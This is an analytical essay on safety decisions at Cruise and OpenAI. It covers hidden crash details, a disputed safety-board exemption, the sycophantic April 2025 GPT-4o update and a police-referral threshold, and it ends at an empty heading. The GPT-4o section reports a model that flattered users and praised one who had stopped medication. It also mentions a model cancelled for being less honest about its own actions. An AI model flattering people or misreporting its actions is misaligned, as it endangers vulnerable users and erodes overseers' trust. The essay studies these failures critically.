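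Cruise still had most of the day to tell regulators that its car had dragged the pedestrian. At 12:13 pm, just after the DMV briefing, Raman asked Fenrick what she thought. Fenrick replied that her bigger concern was that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved" after running over the pedestrian. Around the same time, engineers showed the crisis team and then the senior leaders a chart of the car's movements that included the dragging. Nobody called NHTSA or the DMV back. At a 6:05 pm meeting, the crisis team's leaders learned that the senior leadership had closed the war room. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that anyone there asked whether the regulators knew about the dragging.

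### Whether to ground the fleet

At the senior leaders' meeting at 12:40 pm, the engineering and safety teams asked whether Cruise should take its cars off the road until it had a quick software fix. The fix was meant to make the cars better at detecting pedestrians underneath them or beyond their immediate surroundings. Vogt and West decided there was too little data to justify a shutdown, given the fleet's overall safety record. Participants recalled Vogt calling the accident an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

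Cruise counted the accident as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving, so a repeat in the following weeks was probably unlikely. But the mileage mainly showed how rarely the cars hit people. The engineers were worried about what a car would do after hitting someone, and Cruise had much less evidence about that, including one very bad result. Koopman argues that a crash throwing a pedestrian into another lane is quite foreseeable. He also thinks it was unwise to let such an immature system move a car by itself after a collision that might have injured somebody.

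Vogt and West had just seen the engineers' analysis when they decided to keep the fleet running, so the decision did not result from a failure to pass on the warning. They knew the car had dragged someone and judged the risk acceptable. The cars stayed on the road until the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and Cruise then paused driverless driving everywhere. On 2 November it recalled the software in 950 cars and reported that it had developed an update that would have kept the car still after the collision.

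### Three written reports

Cruise had to give NHTSA a written report within one day of learning of the crash, and the form required "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal wrote the draft. He later told investigators he had not known about the dragging. At 11:30 am on 3 October, as the DMV briefing was starting, he sent the draft to Fenrick, another lawyer, Andrew Rubenstein, and a communications director. The draft described how the car had hit the woman but did not mention that it had then dragged her.

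The reviewers replaced "launching" with "deflecting" in the account of how the Nissan threw the woman, added that she had earlier passed "completely" through the Cruise car's lane, and deleted a remark that the crash had not damaged the car. None of them discussed adding that the car had dragged her, though Fenrick had called the movement the biggest issue that morning and Rubenstein had told a colleague that the video for NHTSA cut out before the car moved again. The reviewers apparently did not compare the draft with what they knew. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 pm.

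Some employees thought that the form only required a description of the collision. Rubenstein later drafted an explanation along these lines, adding that Cruise had already shown NHTSA the full video at the morning meeting, although he had noted that day that the video cut out. Quinn Emanuel found the narrow reading of the form hard to reconcile with the words "post-crash details". The employee who had set up Cruise's system for these reports agreed that they should include the dragging, but had been on holiday at the time.

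Cruise's procedure for the ten-day report was even weaker. The paralegal could decide alone whether there was anything new to add, and needed approval only if he thought there was, so nobody would check whether he had missed something. He asked three colleagues in a chat message whether there were any updates on the incident, and "in particular, any status on the ped?" One replied, "Unfortunately no." The colleague meant that he had no news of the woman's medical condition, but the paralegal took it as an answer to both questions. After finding no updates in the incident database either, he reported that there were none and repeated the original account.

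Cruise filed this report on 10 October, according to Quinn Emanuel, or 11 October, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. *Forbes* had already reported the dragging on 6 October, citing a local politician, after asking Cruise for comment and getting no answer to its question. The communications team could have told the paralegal about the article, but his procedure involved them only if he decided to make a change.

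After the suspension, GM urged Bleich to look into the two reports, neither of which he had seen. He asked a colleague whether Cruise had told NHTSA about the second movement, and learned that it had done so only through the video. On 1 November, he wrote that the most important thing was "to be complete and accurate in our reporting". Rubenstein objected that the thirty-day report did not need to include the dragging, because Cruise was about to describe it in its recall notice. After more pressure from GM, Bleich had the dragging added to the report.

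The new sentence in the 3 November report described the car as "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary". This was mild language for dragging an injured woman along a street, but it was the first time Cruise had disclosed the dragging in one of these reports. Cruise added the sentence only after a senior executive and the parent company had intervened and its permit had been suspended.

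Quinn Emanuel recommended that both a regulatory lawyer and either a senior engineer or chief safety officer approve every future accident report. This would probably have caught the mistake in the ten-day report, which only the paralegal had read. It might not have corrected the one-day report, because its reviewers already knew of the movement. They would also have needed to check that the draft described each important thing they knew about the accident.

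The firm also argued that lawyers and government affairs staff, not an engineer like Wood, should be responsible for disclosure to regulators. That is a reasonable view of who should have the authority, but two lawyers at the NHTSA briefing knew about the movement and also said nothing. Putting a lawyer in charge would have helped only if the job clearly included telling officials about the movement.

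### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence "does not establish" that Cruise's leaders or employees set out to mislead regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. Its strongest argument was that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours and played it to the city's departments the same afternoon. A company trying to hide the dragging from one agency would be unlikely to show it to several others, because the agencies could talk to each other, and they did.

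Other evidence points towards an intention to deceive. One interviewee recalled a colleague who had been in the DMV briefing saying, "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask". Another remembered hearing that Cruise had "dodged a bullet". The firm accepted that some senior staff were relieved, but thought this did not prove that they had originally intended to deceive. That seems fair for the morning briefings, but it is less convincing as a defence of the silence that followed, since Fenrick had recognised by 12:13 pm that the regulators did not understand what had happened. The DMV did not receive its own copy of the full video until 13 October. It had asked for footage, and Cruise had first shown it a different video without the clearest camera angles.

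The investigation had limits, most of which the firm acknowledged. The firm interviewed no regulators, so its account of what officials saw relied mainly on Cruise's employees and documents. Some former staff and contractors did not give interviews. The firm did not assess whether the cars or Cruise's safety procedures were adequate, and it was still reviewing documents when it published. Its clients were Cruise and GM, but it published many messages that embarrassed them, and readers can use these to question its conclusion.

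In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" an investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office reported in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company admitted the charge. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the case if Cruise breaks the terms.

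Cruise's admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, although the charge concerned the written report and the firm's main argument was about the videos. The prosecutors' announcement does not identify any employee who had the criminal intent, and the paralegal who filed the report said he knew nothing of the dragging. No jury tested the evidence, and a company may admit a charge to avoid the risk and cost of a trial. But after admitting the charge, Cruise can no longer rely on Quinn Emanuel's report to show that the omission was an innocent mistake.

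Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself, publishing the results and sharing some privileged documents. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* attributes the relatively light penalty to this cooperation. By then, Cruise had resumed driving in Phoenix and Dallas with human supervision. By the time Quinn Emanuel reported, eleven employees directly or indirectly involved in the briefings had left, and the company had cut 24 percent of its workforce.

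Cruise agreed to pay the Public Utilities Commission a penalty of $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, after first offering $75,000. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and to report regularly on its safety for at least two years. NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known of the dragging when it filed both of the incomplete reports. Cruise also reviewed its older crash reports and added details it had left out of four of them about what its driving software had done. Those four crashes happened at low speed and caused no severe injuries.

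## OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board: a dispute over what the lawyers had said

The dispute at OpenAI is over whether Sam Altman, the chief executive, attributed to the company's lawyers an opinion they had never given. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, has sworn that Altman told her the legal department had excused a new model from a safety review, and that this was untrue. They were discussing whether anyone had to check the model for dangers. In the earlier cases, somebody already had evidence of a fault, as at Cruise, where lawyers knew what the car had done and didn't volunteer it.

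In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, partly because of complaints from Murati, and he returned within days. Most of the sworn evidence emerged later, when Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

### A joint board with Microsoft

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, uses OpenAI's models in its own products. The two companies created the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint committee separate from OpenAI's board of directors, to review releases of these models. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) wrote that the DSB approved decisions by either company to deploy models "above a certain capability threshold". It had no say over whether to train a model.

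Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) dates the review process to 2021. A model that crossed an agreed threshold needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. Staff documented in detail the risks they had found and the tests they had run, and Microsoft later checked the finished product separately.

In its statement, OpenAI said GPT-4 was the first model to qualify for review but did not specify the threshold. People could therefore disagree about whether modified versions of GPT-4 needed their own review.

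Even a completed review offered limited reassurance. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified that the DSB's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. She compared making AI models to alchemy.

### The test in India

Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 in India, in an early form of its Bing chatbot called Sydney, before the DSB had approved it. The journalist Keach Hagey reported this in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025 and in a book. Summaries of Hagey's work differ on who was responsible. *OpenAI #12*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, says that Altman allowed Microsoft to launch the test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says only that Microsoft ran the test without approval and that Altman failed to tell the directors. In the second account, Altman's fault was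 keeping quiet afterwards, and he may have learned of the test too late to stop it.

The missing approval does not show that the model was dangerous. Microsoft wrote that it and OpenAI had extensively tested the model behind Bing Chat before a limited preview. Mowshowitz suggests that the experiment may have affected all later AI models because its results entered their training data, but this is speculative.

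The precedent is a better reason for concern. If a company can skip the review whenever a model seems harmless, it is relying on the judgement the review is meant to check. A trouble-free release then makes the next exception easier to justify, much as each safe shuttle flight made it easier for NASA to waive its launch constraint again.

### What Murati said under oath

The jury watched Murati's recorded deposition on 6 May 2026. According to AI Directory's summary of a report in The Verge, Altman told her that OpenAI's legal team had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, and Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quotes her as saying that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". She said she then made sure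 that the model went through the DSB.

Her quoted words show that the two accounts differed, but not exactly what Kwon had said. He might have thought the model needed a review, or he might have given no opinion. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's article, the company's head lawyer denied saying the model was exempt. Since "legal" is a department, Altman might also have spoken to a different lawyer, and Murati's check with Kwon would not have ruled that out.

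Windows Central, also drawing on the Wall Street Journal, describes a screenshot, apparently from Murati's Slack messages, in which Altman reported the legal team's view. The screenshot would be good evidence of what Altman told Murati, but it couldn't show what the lawyers had told him.

### Which model, and did the DSB review it?

The summaries of Murati's testimony mention only a new model, which was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, wrote a memo that autumn with a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from 1 October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer called this "the Turbo matter" and named the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

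Accounts conflict on what happened to the model. Murati said she sent it through the DSB. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended at the trial that Altman had released it without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra. Mowshowitz also writes of a "decision not to go through the safety board". Sutskever replied "I don't know" when OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether the DSB had reviewed it.

Murati's account deserves the most weight because she was describing her own actions. Molo was asking an expert witness to assume certain facts, and KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge told the jury that lawyers' questions and statements are not facts. Both versions could be partly right if the model reached the DSB only after its release, but that is a guess. The DSB's dated records would settle the dispute.

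Molo's expert was David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour. Schizer said that if the facts were as Molo described, the directors could not accept such conduct even if the model later proved safe. Mowshowitz, who thinks Altman deserved to lose his job, says skipping the review was "not crazy" in itself but objects to the alleged lie about the lawyer. The two positions are compatible. An executive can reasonably argue that a modified model needs no new review, but colleagues can weigh that argument only if they know whether it came from the executive or the lawyer.

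### Legal advice at second hand

If Altman had told Murati that he saw no need for a review, she could have asked for his reasons and disagreed with them. As head of the company's technology, she was well placed to judge how far the model differed from GPT-4. A statement that the lawyers had already decided is much harder to challenge. The lawyers aren't there to explain their reasoning, which may depend on an agreement the listener has never read. Companies also tend to keep legal advice confidential to protect attorney-client privilege, so the listener may not expect to see the original. The person passing on the advice may also want a particular answer, as chief executives usually do when they have a product to launch.

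Advice can also change meaning without anyone lying. Suppose an executive asks a lawyer whether the agreement with Microsoft requires a review of an updated version of an approved model. The lawyer reads the agreement and says it probably doesn't, as long as the new version is no more capable. The executive tells a colleague that legal has said no review is needed, and the colleague tells the launch team that legal has cleared the model. The launch team doesn't hear about the condition, and may mistake the lawyer's reading of a contract for a judgement about safety.

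Murati could check what she had heard by asking Kwon what he had said, which took no legal training. A technology chief can ask a company lawyer that question without accusing anyone. She also did not need to know why the accounts differed before acting, because a review was the cautious choice whatever the reason.

### What the directors could check

By the autumn of 2023, OpenAI had three independent directors: Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They did not work at the company and depended on its executives to tell them what was going on. Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley at the offices about as often as the board met. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified in a recorded deposition that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe Altman.

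The directors could check some of what Altman told them, because some of his claims were specific enough that a director who doubted them knew what to ask. In the winter of 2022, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, he said the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

They had no such starting point with the Indian test, because they had never heard of it. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was similar. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about its release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but Mowshowitz, summarizing Hagey's article, also reports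 that Altman gave the directors no advance notice.

The claim about legal advice reached the independent directors through two intermediaries. Murati told Sutskever what she had learned from Kwon, and Sutskever put it in a 52-page memo that the directors had asked him to write. He sent it to the three of them as a disappearing email. He left Altman out because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions about his own conduct "disappear".

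Sutskever had not asked Kwon about any of it. He testified that he "fully believed" Murati, who had supplied most or all of his screenshots, and that it "didn't occur to" him to speak to the other people named in the memo. He also had no first-hand knowledge of whether Altman supported or opposed a review of GPT-4 Turbo, though he thought at the time that he knew. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. He now regards second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

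The memo therefore accused Altman of misreporting a lawyer's opinion without anyone having gone back to the lawyer to confirm what that opinion was. Murati's version was probably accurate, since Hagey also reports that the lawyer contradicted Altman, but the directors could not tell this from the memo alone. The memo suggested people for them to interview, but Sutskever did not know whether they had done so.

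Asking Kwon directly about a conversation with Altman was also riskier for the directors than for Murati, because Altman might have heard that they were investigating him. Their secrecy protected the inquiry but made it harder to check the evidence, and it lost them support afterwards. According to Mowshowitz, they did not tell even Murati why they had dismissed Altman, although they were counting on her to run the company. Murati, who was best placed to say that Altman had misled her, testified that she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

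A month after the dismissal, according to ETV Bharat, OpenAI announced that its new Safety Advisory Group would send its reports to company leaders and directors at the same time. This would make directors less dependent on the chief executive, though they would still have to understand the reports. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the directors appointed after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

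### Altman's answer and the verdict

Altman told the jury on 12 May 2026 that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and felt bad about the "misunderstandings". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him saying he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". His denial of deceiving the board does not directly address Murati's allegation, because she was an executive, not a director.

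OpenAI could also point to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which its new directors had commissioned. Fortune (2024) reported that the firm found a loss of trust, but concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the old board had not let him respond to its concerns. According to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace him. The review could have reached these conclusions even if Altman had misreported a lawyer's opinion, because they concern whether the directors had to dismiss him.

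Zico Kolter, an OpenAI director and AI safety researcher, testified that in his experience the company had not put profit before safety. He joined the board in August 2024, so his testimony is weak evidence about GPT-4 Turbo.

The witnesses had interests in the dispute. Musk owns a competing AI developer, and OpenAI argued that he was suing mainly to undermine a rival, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati had started another AI company. Toner and McCauley were defending their decision to dismiss Altman. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year and now ran his own AI company. But he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. His admissions about relying on Murati are fairly credible because they weaken his own memo.

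The witnesses also gave their depositions in 2025, about two years after the events, and Sutskever often could not remember details. The court had unsealed only parts of the depositions before the trial, according to TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026), and the jury saw recordings that the lawyers chose to play.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Neither she nor the jury had to decide whether Altman had misrepresented legal advice or whether the DSB had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the judge had made clear early on that she did not want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers. Musk said he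 would appeal, but a higher court could rule on whether he sued in time without considering what Kwon had said.

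## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: testers' doubts against good metrics

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo depends on what was said in a private conversation, but OpenAI has itself described how it came to release a flawed version of ChatGPT in April 2025. Some of its expert testers thought the new version felt wrong. The company released it anyway because the measurements looked good, then withdrew it within days.

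The new version was an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI published its main explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. That November, a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), added accounts from current and former employees, some of them anonymous.

### A model trained to please

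Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI wrote that the update not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The cause lay in the last stage of training, in which the model writes answers, several signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which people sometimes use to reward an answer for agreeing with them. The company's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, including some to the chatbot's memory, had each looked useful alone but had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

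### What the review could measure

OpenAI collected four kinds of evidence before releasing an update.

| Evidence | What it covered | Result in April 2025 | Formal power to block a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | None described |
| Spot checks by experts | How the model felt in conversation | "Slightly off", according to some testers | None described |
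| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed | Yes |
| Small user trials (A/B tests) | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Good | None described |

OpenAI also had tests for deception and made-up facts, but mostly used them to track progress. None of its launch tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, discourages it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic developed such a test in 2022. A sycophantic model could therefore pass all of OpenAI's launch tests, leaving the testers' impressions as the only check on its release.

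### Version HH

Engineers built many candidates for the update and shortlisted those with the best scores for intelligence and safety. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a version called HH did best in user trials. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy.

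OpenAI described a weaker warning, writing that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves but passed on only a general unease to the decision-makers, without naming sycophancy. Alternatively, OpenAI may have softened a clearer warning in its published account. The original messages would settle the question, but they are not public.

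The decision-makers knew that the testers had doubts. OpenAI wrote that it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and chose to launch because trial users liked it. It did not say who made the decision, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) listed that among its open questions in July. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update but may not have had the final say.

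OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising them absurdly. In one exchange collected by Georgetown Law, a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

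The previous version, called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic, though less so. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, as Fortune reported, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. OpenAI publicly described the restored version as having "more balanced responses".

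### Why the doubts lost

Experienced testers can notice a change before they can describe it, since much of what they know is tacit. But an executive who hears only that a model seems "slightly off" can't tell a serious fault from a matter of taste, or know who might get hurt and how badly. The review also had no heading for sycophancy, so nobody had to confirm or dismiss the testers' doubts. By contrast, anyone could use the trial results to compare two versions without trying either. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position to the shuttle engineers, whose managers wanted a danger proved in numbers.

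The good results from the user trials were also weaker evidence than they appeared. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings, and the trials counted thumbs-up ratings among their measures. A model trained to win approval will probably win it in a trial, whether its answers have become more helpful or only more flattering.

The return rate had a similar weakness. Turley's team had made it an important measure of success, and a spokesperson said OpenAI watched it because it showed that ChatGPT was useful. But in autumn 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers had worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use caused those outcomes, but it gave the company a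 reason to ask why people were coming back to HH.

OpenAI had received another warning in March, when Altman and other leaders got strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into it. The staff who investigated misuse were searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of distress. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company began to connect the emails, the study and the testers' complaint only after the update had failed.

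### How an average hides a few disasters

A trial like this can miss serious harm to a few users, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that 10,000 people try both versions of a chatbot and 55 percent prefer the new one. Ten of the 10,000 are in a fragile mental state, and the new version's constant agreement pushes two of them into a serious crisis.

If those two people switched their votes from the new version to the old one, the new version's share would fall from 55 percent to 54.98 percent. Nobody would notice, because chance alone could easily move the result by half a percentage point, which is 25 times as much. The two might even vote for the new version, because it agrees with them. If the company then released it to 500 million people and the same proportion had a crisis, that would be 100,000 people.

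A vote also counts a mild preference the same as a catastrophe. Suppose a slightly better answer adds one point, a slightly worse one subtracts one, and a crisis subtracts 1,000. The new version gains 1,000 points from its lead in the vote and loses 2,000 from the two crises, so it does more harm than good. Someone has to decide how many points a crisis subtracts, which is an ethical judgement, and a company that goes by the vote alone has in effect chosen one point.

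A larger trial would not help much unless somebody also looked for the right conversations. In a sample from after August 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. At that rate, a trial of 10,000 users would include about seven such people. The figure does not show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms.

### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

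In its May account, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as those with deception and personality, as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give spot checks more weight, add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish each update's known limitations.

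Outsiders could not check much of this at first. In July, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

The first firm evidence came in August, in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a test of sycophancy where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main fast model 0.052. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers fell by 69 percent on the free version and 75 percent on the paid one. OpenAI had therefore built the missing test, but it had also used a sycophancy score to train GPT-5, so the model may have learned to avoid mainly the kinds of flattery that the score detects. Experts cited by Georgetown Law had warned that later models might flatter people more skilfully.

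OpenAI still launched GPT-5 in August without testing for two dangers: emotional dependence on the chatbot, and conversations with people who show signs of delusion or mania. In May it had named over-reliance and mental health as safety concerns, but in August it wrote that such problems were hard to measure, partly because they seemed rare. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, reports later tests of the August model, which gave acceptable answers in 51 percent of the cases on emotional dependence and 27 percent of those on mental health. An update released on 3 October scored 98 and 93 percent. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so these results are not failure rates for ordinary use, but its decision-makers had no such results in August.

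By 2026, OpenAI was also estimating how often a model would break particular rules in typical conversations. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it estimated that about 0.05 percent of answers would violate its harassment policy before other safeguards were applied. Estimates like this reveal rare harms only in categories that somebody has thought of.

The clearest sign that behaviour can now block a launch came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled a model that had become less honest about its own actions and less likely to ask permission (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*). The cancellation is good evidence for the general promise that behaviour can block a launch, but weaker evidence that testers' impressions could do so when every measurement looks good, which was the situation in April 2025.

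The commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

### What the lawsuits allege

OpenAI describes the April update as a mistake, but several lawsuits allege that the company made its models sycophantic on purpose. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General alleged that OpenAI had designed the feature to draw users into ever deeper conversations. Eight more states sued in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these states present sycophancy as evidence that the company was trying to increase engagement and build dependency.

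A private complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), alleges that Altman overruled the safety team and compressed months of testing into a week before GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024. Lines, who has bipolar disorder, attempted suicide in March 2025 after GPT-4o had allegedly encouraged his religious delusions for weeks. The April update cannot have caused this, because OpenAI had not yet released it. The New York Times investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, but it did not tie those cases to the few days when HH was in use.

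The employees' accounts give the states some support, since they suggest that HH's ability to bring people back counted in its favour. But they do not show that anyone wanted users to become dependent. OpenAI withdrew HH quickly, which makes it more likely that the company had misread its evidence, though its decision to keep GG suggests that it would accept some sycophancy in return for a more capable model.

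### Should an impression be able to stop a launch?

The software developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the testers' vibe checks (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's account). That is easy to say in hindsight, since the testers were right this time, but OpenAI has not published how often they disliked an update that turned out to be harmless. Almost any update changes the model's tone a little, and somebody on the team will probably dislike it.

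A veto based on such reactions could be arbitrary. OpenAI acknowledges that vibe checks involve "judgment and taste", and the Model Behavior team's taste had helped to make ChatGPT warmer and less cautious and robotic. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default, some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. A few employees with a veto could impose their preferences on hundreds of millions of people, and an engineer whose work they blocked would have no way to prove them wrong.

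A vague doubt can justify a short delay without justifying a veto. The testers could have used the time to collect HH's 20 worst answers, or to give HH and GG the same 100 bad business ideas and count the approving answers from each. If HH had done no worse than GG, the launch could have gone ahead a few days late. If it had done much worse, the decision-makers would have had a number to weigh against the real trial's result, whether that was 55 percent or some other figure.

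## The Tumbler Ridge account: reviewers' concern and the threshold for calling the police

In April 2025, OpenAI's testers could say only that a new model felt wrong. Two months later, some OpenAI staff had a much more specific concern about one ChatGPT user, and the company assessed that concern against a rule on when to call the police.

The two sides in the later lawsuits agree on the main events. In June 2025, an automated system flagged the user's account, and people at OpenAI reviewed it. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. After the police released her name, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account.

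### From a worry to a yes or no

In a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that the human review had to determine whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI concluded that the user had broken its rules but decided not to refer the account. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) paraphrased a company spokeswoman as saying that a referral required "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

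A reviewer's worry comes in degrees. Someone reading violent messages may think the writer more dangerous than most people but still unlikely to hurt anyone, and may change their mind after another day's messages. Somebody at the company has to turn that degree of worry into a yes or no on calling the police, much as a capability threshold turns a range of test scores into a verdict on a model. OpenAI's rule required a case to meet two conditions. Strong evidence on one could not make up for weak evidence on the other, so a very credible threat would fail if nothing indicated when it might be carried out.

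OpenAI has also described the rule in different ways. O'Leary wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". That is narrower than a credible and imminent risk, because a person can be dangerous without making a plan or typing it into a chatbot.

"Imminent" is the harder of the two conditions to apply. The shooting came eight months after the ban, so if the word means "within days", OpenAI was probably right in June that no attack was imminent. But the police could have used the information at any time in those eight months. Imminence is a poor test of whether police should know about someone, though it is a sensible one for emergencies in which officers must act within hours.

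### Two summaries of one account

People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. Suppose, as OpenAI's explanation suggests, that she gave no target or date. A reviewer could then have summarised the account for a senior colleague in either of these invented ways:

> Over several days, the user wrote violent scenarios involving guns. The messages name no target or date. We found no imminent plan and have banned the account.

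> Over several days, the user kept bringing up gun violence. Two reviewers think she is a credible threat to real people. We can't tell from her messages when she might act, and we won't see any more of them after the ban.

Both summaries are accurate. In the first, the missing date counts as evidence that no attack is near, and a busy executive would probably agree that the case falls short of the threshold. In the second, the missing date is a gap in what OpenAI could see, and the executive must decide how to respond to a credible threat of unknown timing, with little help from the rule. Like a low score in a model test, what reviewers find in a user's messages is best treated as a lower bound on the danger.

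According to the Journal, police had also visited the user's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, which OpenAI's reviewers probably didn't know. The police and the reviewers, who had the user's messages, each held part of the evidence, much as GM's engineers and lawyers did with the ignition switch. This is a good argument for a lower threshold for calling the police, because a company can report a worrying account without working out by itself how dangerous the user is.

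A report to the police might not have stopped the shooting. British Columbia's government asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). A call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, might have led officers to review the shooter's access to guns again, but they had intervened before without preventing the shooting.

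### Reasons for a high bar

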